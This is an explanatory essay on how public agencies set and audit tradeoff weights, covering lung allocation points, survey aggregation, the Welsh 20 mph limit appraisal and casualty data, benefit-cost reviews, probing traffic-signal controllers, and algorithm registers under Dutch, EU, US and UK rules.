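There was also a fairness argument for the plan. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito of MIT argued in the *Boston Globe* that whiter and better-off schools had more than their share of the popular times, and that the new timetable would have spread these evenly. It is hard to tell from the size of a protest whether the protesters will lose a lot or are well organised.

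None of the approved aims was to keep schools close to their existing times. A survey about preferred times doesn't measure the disruption of leaving the existing ones either, since a family that would mildly prefer 8:30 to 7:30 may have built its working week around 9:30. Adding up the minutes of change would have helped only partly, because moving one school by 120 minutes would count the same as moving four similar schools by 30 minutes each. Squaring each change before adding gives a penalty of 14,400 for the single move and 3,600 for the four smaller ones, which better matches the trouble of rearranging a family's day. The district could have asked families about the size of the change before running the optimiser, and shown them a few complete timetables before adopting one.

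### Points for a pair of lungs

The American transplant network collected weights more directly. Since March 2023 it has ranked candidates for donated lungs by a composite score of up to 100 points. While designing the score, it invited patients, donor families, transplant staff and the general public to compare the goals two at a time and say how much more important one was than the other, a method called the analytic hierarchy process.

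Suppose someone says that urgency is twice as important as long-term survival and four times as important as a short journey for the organ, and that survival is twice as important as the journey. The weights are then in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method finds the weights that fit them best. As in swing weighting, people also need to know the range of possible outcomes for each goal.

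The exercise didn't set the final weights by itself. The network's lung committee considered the answers alongside simulations of who would get a transplant and who would die waiting. It chose these:

| Factor | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after the transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, height or immune sensitivity | 15 |
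| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |
| Ease of getting the organ to the patient | 10 |

The previous score gave urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant, which it measured over only one year. Under the new weights, being under 18 counts four-fifths as much as the full difference between the least and most medically urgent patients. A committee can defend that, since children have more years to lose and small lungs are scarce, but few people would notice such a large claim in a table of percentages.

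After the launch, patients with type O blood were getting transplants at a lower rate than others. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, while those lungs can go to patients of any type. In September 2023 the network changed the points for blood type in favour of type O patients. It didn't need to ask the public again, because the aim was still to help patients who are hard to match, and the original points had failed to achieve it.

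### Combining the answers

Even a perfect survey leaves an agency with thousands of different opinions. In the Amsterdam prices, enabling nine more residents to use public transport is worth less than bringing key facilities within 15 minutes of one resident. Most participants can presumably use public transport already, so the average reflects little of what access would mean to someone who can't. The weight the public gives to a minority's needs can also vary widely between surveys. In the ministry's consultation, the panel put access for disabled people among its top four goals.

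Suppose a city asks 100 people to divide 100% between step-free access and shorter travel times. Forty-five commuters give step-free access 0%, 40 other residents give it 10%, and 15 disabled residents give it 80%. The mean weight for access is (45 × 0 + 40 × 10 + 15 × 80)/100, or 16%. The median, the middle answer when all 100 are ranked, is 10%.

The city can afford either a station lift, which scores 60 for access and 0 for time, or a faster junction, which scores 0 for access and 10 for time:

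| Rule | Weight on access | Lift | Junction | City builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16% | 9.6 | 8.4 | Lift |
| Median | 10% | 6.0 | 9.0 | Junction |

A direct vote would also choose the junction, by 85 to 15, because only people who give access a weight of more than about 14% prefer the lift. The mean reflects how strongly the disabled residents feel, but it also rewards exaggeration. If the 40 other residents wanted the junction and claimed to give access no weight, the mean would fall to 12% and they would get it. The median is harder to manipulate this way, but it would stay at 10% even if the disabled residents gave access a weight of 100%.

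The mean doesn't reliably protect a minority either. With only 5 disabled residents and 55 commuters, the mean falls to 8% and the junction wins under either rule, even though those 5 residents need the lift just as much as a larger group would.

Medians also cause problems when there are more than two goals. If three equal groups each put all their weight on a different goal, the median weight on every goal is zero.

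The choice of units can also change the average. Suppose three groups of equal size think preventing a death is worth 100,000, 300,000 and 1 million hours of delay. The mean is 467,000 hours. Expressed as deaths per million hours, the same answers are 10, 3.3 and 1, and their mean of 4.8 converts back to only 209,000 hours per death. With either unit, the median is 300,000 hours and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three answers) is 311,000. The geometric mean is the usual choice for combining comparisons like those in the lung exercise.

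An agency should therefore choose its rule before it sees the answers. It can also keep a basic interest out of the calculation. If the city first commits to step-free access at every station, disabled residents' access no longer depends on how the other 85 or 95 people answer the survey, and the public can set the weights for spending the remaining money.

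## Checking which weights a system actually uses

A city that asks its residents for weights still has to check that its procedures follow them. Officials may approve projects that fail at the published prices, analysts may make spreadsheet errors, and a signal controller may ignore pedestrians because its designers left them out of the reward. An outsider can look for the weights actually used by working backwards from past decisions, redoing the calculation, testing the controller, or asking the agency to disclose them.

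### What a higher speed limit implied

In 1987 the US government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2002) treated each state's choice as a trade of lives for time. The higher limit raised speeds by about 2 mph and death rates by roughly 35%. In the 21 states that adopted it and had complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each extra death.

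Valuing those hours at the average wage, about $12.30 in 1997 dollars, gives $1.54 million per death. A state that accepted this tradeoff must have valued the hours at least as much as the life, so $1.54 million is an upper bound on its value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's official value at the time was at least $2.5 million. The department's current values equate one death with 628,000 hours, five times the number these states accepted.

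The bound depends on several assumptions. States made their choice before anyone had seen the results, so the bound should be based on the deaths they expected. A legislature that expected deaths to rise by 10% instead of 35% would have expected to gain about 440,000 hours per death. The choice also has to reflect the wishes of the public, not just those of the best-organised drivers. The bound also depends on the dollar value placed on an hour, and falls to $770,000 if that value is half the average wage. Even if all the assumptions hold, the sampling error might be about a third of the estimate, or roughly $500,000.

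Lave and Elias raise the more basic objection that evaluations of the 65 mph limit counted only its local effects. The new limit let highway patrols move officers from catching speeders on the interstates to other roads and other safety work, as many patrol chiefs had wanted. If that prevented enough deaths elsewhere, a state could have saved time without losing lives overall, and researchers could not infer the price of a death from its decision.

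A single decision gives only an upper or lower bound on the weight a city places on avoiding a death. Suppose a city accepts a lower speed limit that adds 300,000 hours of travel time per death avoided and rejects another that adds 900,000. Its weight lies somewhere between the two. If it then rejects a limit that adds only 200,000 hours per death avoided, no single weight fits all three decisions. The city may be inconsistent, or it may care about something the calculation leaves out, such as which neighbourhood gains, and an observer can't tell which from the decisions alone.

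### Do the published prices predict what gets built?

Researchers can test whether an agency follows its own prices by studying many of its decisions. If it does, projects with higher benefit-cost ratios should be more likely to be built. In Norway, the ratio is virtually uncorrelated with a road project's chance of entering the National Transport Plan, according to *Why don't cost-benefit results count for more?* (2016).

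Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2015), in *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?*, compared Norway with Sweden. They too found that neither benefits nor costs seemed to affect which projects Norway selected. In Sweden, benefit-cost ratios strongly influenced civil servants, especially for expensive projects, but influenced politicians only weakly, and only for small projects. Governments in both countries tended to favour regions where they had strong electoral support, although no official guidance includes this weight.

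A weak correlation doesn't prove that the official prices have no influence. Norway's mountains and scattered population give many of its road projects low benefit-cost ratios, and when the ratios are all similar, other considerations will decide which projects are chosen. The prices can also influence projects before selection, which a study of only the final list would miss. Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018) found no correlation between a Swedish project's rate of return and its chance of entering the final programme, which politicians decide. But the requirement to carry out the analysis seemed to make planners trim their proposals, cutting costs without losing much of the benefit.

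These studies also cannot show which weight the politicians reject, because a minister who thinks the official value of time is too high may choose the same road as one who wants to help a remote county.

### A Welsh decision against the official prices

In Wales, ministers could see exactly how far they were departing from the official prices. On 17 September 2023 the country cut its default speed limit on restricted roads, which are mostly streets with closely spaced street lights, from 30 to 20 mph. The appraisal in the Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order* (2022) covers 30 years:

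| Effect | Value in 2022 prices |
|---|---|
| Longer journeys | −£6,351m |
| Fewer deaths and injuries | +£1,391m |
| More walking and cycling | +£505m |
| Lower emissions | +£4.5m |
| Road signs, markings and other direct costs | −£32.5m |
| Net result | −£4,483m |

At these prices, the policy brings 30 pence of benefits for every pound of costs. Julie James, the climate change minister, nevertheless signed a declaration that "the benefits justify the likely costs".

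Her officials had written that ministers would want to decide how much weight to give longer journeys. They also calculated the result without the longer journeys, following draft Welsh guidance. This turns the loss into a gain of £1.87 billion, or £58 of benefits for every pound of direct costs.

The appraisal makes it possible to work out what James's decision implied. If everything else stays the same, the policy breaks even when either an hour is worth 29% of its official price or deaths and injuries are worth 4.2 times theirs. The appraisal valued preventing a death at £1.65 million in 2010 prices, so the second change would raise that to about £7 million.

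James need not have held either view. She may have doubted the forecast of longer journeys, or given weight to benefits that the officials had not priced, such as less noise and closer communities. The officials thought those benefits could be large but were unlikely to close the gap under their central estimates. She may also have thought that short delays don't matter. The officials estimated that 95% of trips would take less than two minutes longer, and that these trips accounted for 74% of the time cost. Varying the appraisal one step at a time shows how much each of these possibilities matters:

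| Change to the appraisal | Net result |
|---|---|
| None | −£4.48bn |
| Safety benefits doubled | −£3.09bn |
| Speeds fall by about half as much | −£1.99bn |
| Delays of less than two minutes left out | +£0.19bn |
| All longer journeys left out | +£1.87bn |

Leaving out the short delays is enough to make the policy worthwhile, although standard British guidance values every minute at the same rate. The row on speeds implies that, at the official prices, the policy looks better if more drivers ignore it, because for each mile an hour of lost speed, the lost time is valued more highly than the safety gained. Anyone who accepts those prices should therefore oppose the lower limit even if it works as intended.

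It is also unclear whose weights the decision reveals. In a representative survey of 1,000 people in November 2020, 81% supported a 20 mph limit. In the government's consultation the following year, 53% of the 6,018 people who responded online opposed it.

### What has happened to casualties

Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), by the Welsh parliament's research service, compares Wales with England and Scotland, where local authorities decide on 20 mph limits. It uses averages over four quarters, up to the second quarter of 2023 and up to the end of 2024:

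| Change between the two periods | Wales | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads | −22.5% | −4.7% | +1.5% |
| Collisions on other roads | −0.2% | −1.3% | −7.4% |
| Casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads | −23.8% | −5.2% | +3.1% |
| Deaths and serious injuries on 20 and 30 mph roads | −11.0% | +0.3% | +8.0% |

The comparison has to combine 20 and 30 mph roads because the limit on most Welsh streets changed from 30 to 20 mph. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *20mph speed limit* explains that, even with no change in safety, this would have increased collisions on 20 mph roads and reduced them on 30 mph roads.

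There is fairly good evidence that the limit made the roads safer. By the end of 2024, Welsh casualties on these roads were about 20% lower than if they had followed the English trend. Nothing similar happened on Welsh roads with higher limits, which shared the same weather, police forces and fuel prices.

The results also test the formula the officials used to predict casualties:

casualties after = casualties before × (new speed / old speed)^α

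With α set at 2.6 for deaths, 1.5 for serious injuries and 1 for slight ones, and with the assumed speeds, the formula gives falls of 37%, 23% and 12%, or about 14% for all casualties together. The actual fall in all casualties was larger. Deaths and serious injuries together fell by 17.4% after adjusting for changes in police reporting, less than the 24% the formula gives.

More recent figures are mixed. Police recorded 1,469 collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2022 but 2% more than in 2024, according to the Welsh Government's annual statistics. *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports 378 casualties on these roads in the second quarter of 2026, down from 584 in the same quarter of 2023. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* presents that quarter as more evidence for the policy. But quarterly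 figures fluctuate, and the final evaluation is not due until 2029.

Reform Wales, which wants to scrap the 20 mph limit, instead cites the 1,361 people killed or seriously injured in 2025 (Peters, 2026, *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped*). That total is a poor test of the limit. Roads with a 60 mph limit had 37% of the fatal and serious collisions that year, more than roads with any other limit. Two of the four Welsh police forces have also switched to a system that classifies more injuries as serious, one of them in May 2023, just before the limit changed.

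Doubling the safety benefits would still leave a loss of £3.1 billion at the official prices, so even excellent casualty figures would not settle the dispute. The length of the delays matters more. Officials assumed that journeys on the affected roads would take 9% longer, and calculated that the policy would break even at a 3% increase if the safety benefits stayed the same. Detailed modelling of four routes had given journey time increases of between 0.3% and 6.7%.

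### Redoing the calculation

When an agency decides by formula, a reviewer can check the arithmetic directly. Economists at the U.S. Department of Transportation review the analyses that applicants for INFRA grants submit. They examine the main assumptions, correct technical errors, vary the most important inputs and consider benefits that have no price. They then assign one of five ratings, which account for uncertainty. A project whose benefits are only likely to exceed its costs gets "Medium" instead of "Medium-High".

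The department's rail crossing example shows why reviewers need to check more than the prices. The project's benefit-cost ratio is 1.4, which would normally be rated "Medium-High". If the applicant counts only the 60% of the cost that the requested grant would cover, the ratio rises to 2.3 and the project appears to deserve "High". The department warns applicants against this mistake.

The length of the analysis has a similar effect, though the right length is less obvious. The example counts 10 years of benefits. Counting 20 years, which is reasonable for a bridge or underpass, raises the ratio to 2.1. Halving the price of an hour barely changes the ratio. A review that checked only whether the applicant had used the official prices would therefore miss the inputs that affect the ratio most.

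The Welsh appraisal's conclusion gives a net loss of £4.54 billion, but its table gives £4.483 billion, and adding up the individual items supports the table. The error makes no practical difference.

The other problem is that the forecast of 22 million extra hours of travel in 2023 under the lower limit counts hours for vehicles, not people. The officials assumed that vehicles would travel 5.61 billion kilometres a year on the affected roads and that average speed would fall from 22.2 to 19.5 mph. Each kilometre would then take 14 seconds longer, which adds up to 22 million vehicle-hours. With about 1.7 people in the average vehicle, the total is roughly 36 million person-hours. The money values do allow for passengers, so the net result is unaffected, but the memorandum's estimate of 67 extra seconds a day for each person in Wales should be nearly two minutes.

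The officials expected the policy to prevent an average of 9 deaths, 98 serious injuries and 219 slight injuries a year. At the appraisal's own prices, the injuries count as much as another 13 deaths. Using the corrected figure, Wales was therefore giving up about 1.7 million person-hours for each death, or equivalent in injuries, prevented, if safety was the only benefit. American states had accepted an extra death for every 125,000 hours saved, though that figure leaves out injuries.

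### Comparing the forecast with the result

A reviewer needs measurements taken after a project opens to tell whether the forecasts in the applicant's spreadsheet came true. Transport for Wales found in its first monitoring report, *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads*, that average speeds had fallen by 4.3 mph and that the share of drivers travelling at 24 mph or less had risen from 20% to 58%.

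The appraisal assumed that the speed of freely moving traffic would fall by 5 mph, which was a reasonably good forecast. Using 4.3 mph in its formulas instead reduces the time cost by about 16%, to £5.3 billion, and the safety benefits by about 13%, to £1.2 billion. The net loss shrinks to roughly £3.6 billion, so correcting the forecast wouldn't have changed the appraisal's conclusion. Transport for Wales' *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (2025) continues the monitoring and also covers journey times, air quality and how drivers and pedestrians behave at crossings.

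Comparisons like this are most useful when an agency applies them to many projects. If its forecasts of time savings are 30% too high on average while its safety forecasts are accurate, each hour actually saved has in effect counted at 1.3 times its published weight relative to safety. The agency could fix that by correcting its forecasts, without changing the published weight.

### Testing a controller

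An engineer can test a signal controller by changing one input, holding the rest fixed, and noting the point at which the decision changes. This works even if nobody outside the company can read the code, provided the engineer can run the software in a simulator.

Suppose the main road has a green light and people are waiting to cross it. The engineer adds approaching cars one at a time until the controller keeps the cars' light green instead of letting the pedestrians cross. Two invented controllers might give these results:

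| People waiting to cross | Cars needed to keep the green, controller A | Cars needed to keep the green, controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 40 | 6 |

Controller A treats each pedestrian as equal to two cars. Controller B detects only that someone has pressed the button, not how many people are waiting, so a lone pedestrian counts as six cars, while each person in a group of 20 counts as less than a third of a car. The designers may have described both controllers as giving priority to pedestrians.

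The same method can reveal factors the controller ignores and hidden limits it applies. If the engineer changes the number of passengers on an approaching bus from zero to 60 and the controller never behaves differently, its weight on bus passengers is zero. If the controller makes a pedestrian who has waited 79 seconds wait for six cars, but makes one who has waited 80 seconds wait for none, it has a maximum wait.

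The engineer needs to repeat the test in quiet and busy periods, because the switching point can depend on other conditions at the junction. For example, a controller may hold back pedestrians to keep a green wave going, or because a queue is about to block the next junction. If the exchange rate varies, the engineer needs to report a range. A controller that learns may also behave erratically in traffic unlike anything in its training, so the tests have to include unusual conditions.

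The switching point shows the exchange rate in a single decision, which may differ from the rate over a whole day. To measure the daily rate, the engineer can run the simulator with two settings and compare total waiting times. If giving pedestrians more priority saves them 20 hours of waiting a day and adds 50 for drivers, the controller's owner is choosing whether to accept 2.5 extra hours of driver waiting for each hour pedestrians save. The tests need repeating after every software update, since an update can change the exchange rates without changing any setting the city controls.

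Someone without access to the software has to rely on records of when the lights changed and who was waiting, which is harder because many things change at once in real traffic. The records may also leave out the people of most interest. For example, if the detectors register only the first cyclist to arrive, nobody can work out from the logs how the controller treats a group of fifty.

### What the public registers disclose

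Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms in online registers, and several have entries for smart traffic lights, which receive data from phones and vehicles as well as from detectors in the road. The province of South Holland (Provincie Zuid-Holland) has one of the fuller entries. The November 2025 version describes two kinds of priority that the lights can give. Absolute priority, meant for emergency services, cuts off the green for other directions. With conditional priority, the controller adjusts its timing where possible to suit an approaching group, such as cyclists or a convoy of lorries.

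A priority framework and local conditions determine how much priority each group gets. The province lists the considerations behind the framework, including the economic value of freight, whether the junction is in a residential area, and the wish to favour buses or bicycles. Officials and politicians update the framework periodically. It was "not yet publicly available", so a resident could learn that lorries sometimes get priority but not how many cyclists would have to wait for each lorry.

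The province also states that there is no "human in the loop" for individual decisions. This is normal for traffic lights, which change too often for anyone to approve each change. People instead set limits, such as the longest a light may stay green, and a separate safety system makes the lights flash if conflicting directions ever get green together. Nobody is present to correct a bad priority as it happens, which is a good reason to publish the framework.

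South Holland collects information that could help outsiders check the framework. It analyses its traffic-light logs every five years to see whether the lights are performing well, and looks at complaints from road users every day. Publishing the average and longest waits for each group from those logs would reveal much of what the framework does, even if the document itself stayed private.

Other entries contain less. *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI)*, Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, mentions possible priority for large groups of cyclists, public transport and heavy freight, but doesn't rank them. The city left the fields for human intervention, risk management and data empty, and now lists the system as out of use. Another entry in the register, *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI) and/or -VRI-ready*, covers lights that staff can control remotely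 from Eindhoven's traffic centre. It gives the system's purpose as keeping important business areas accessible and explains that staff can intervene, but it has no ranking or weights either. Eindhoven's own traffic light policy is far more informative than any of these entries because it lists priorities junction by junction.

The register doesn't classify similar systems consistently. It lists Amsterdam's lights under "Other algorithms", those controlled from Eindhoven under "Impactful algorithms", and a third body's smart lights under "High-Risk AI-system". Yet two of the three descriptions begin by stating that the algorithm has a low impact.

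Some agencies may be unable to disclose much because they don't know how their own systems work. *Opvolging eerdere brief over VerkeersRegelInstallaties en mogelijke verwerking van persoonsgegevens* (2024), a letter from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) to the transport minister, describes a municipality that could not properly answer basic questions about its smart traffic lights, including which personal data the system collected, why it needed them and who was responsible for them. The authority strongly suspected the same problem elsewhere. The letter concerns privacy rather than priorities, but a municipality that cannot establish who processes its data may also struggle to find out what weights its supplier has set.

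### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when they are safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A component can qualify if its failure would endanger people. It is therefore debatable whether software counts as high-risk if it only divides green time while a separate system prevents conflicting greens, as in South Holland.

For a high-risk system, the EU AI Act requires the provider to document what the system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its different parameters. This documentation comes close to a statement of weights, but the provider keeps it for regulators and doesn't have to publish it. Road traffic systems are listed in national registers instead of the EU's public database. The Act also exempts them from the fundamental rights assessment that public bodies must make for most other high-risk systems, and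 from the right to an explanation of individual decisions. As passed in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as road traffic.

American federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of the ways they use AI. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, also requires them to test high-impact systems and assess their effects before using them. The memorandum doesn't bind states and cities, which run most traffic signals. In the UK, government policy requires central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. Publishing these records is optional for local authorities.

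None of these rules obliges an agency to publish its tradeoff weights. A resident can file a freedom-of-information request, which in Britain covers recorded information that a public authority already holds. The resident could obtain a settings file or a priority framework this way, unless an exemption such as commercial confidentiality applies, but not a weight that an engineer found by trial and error and never wrote down.
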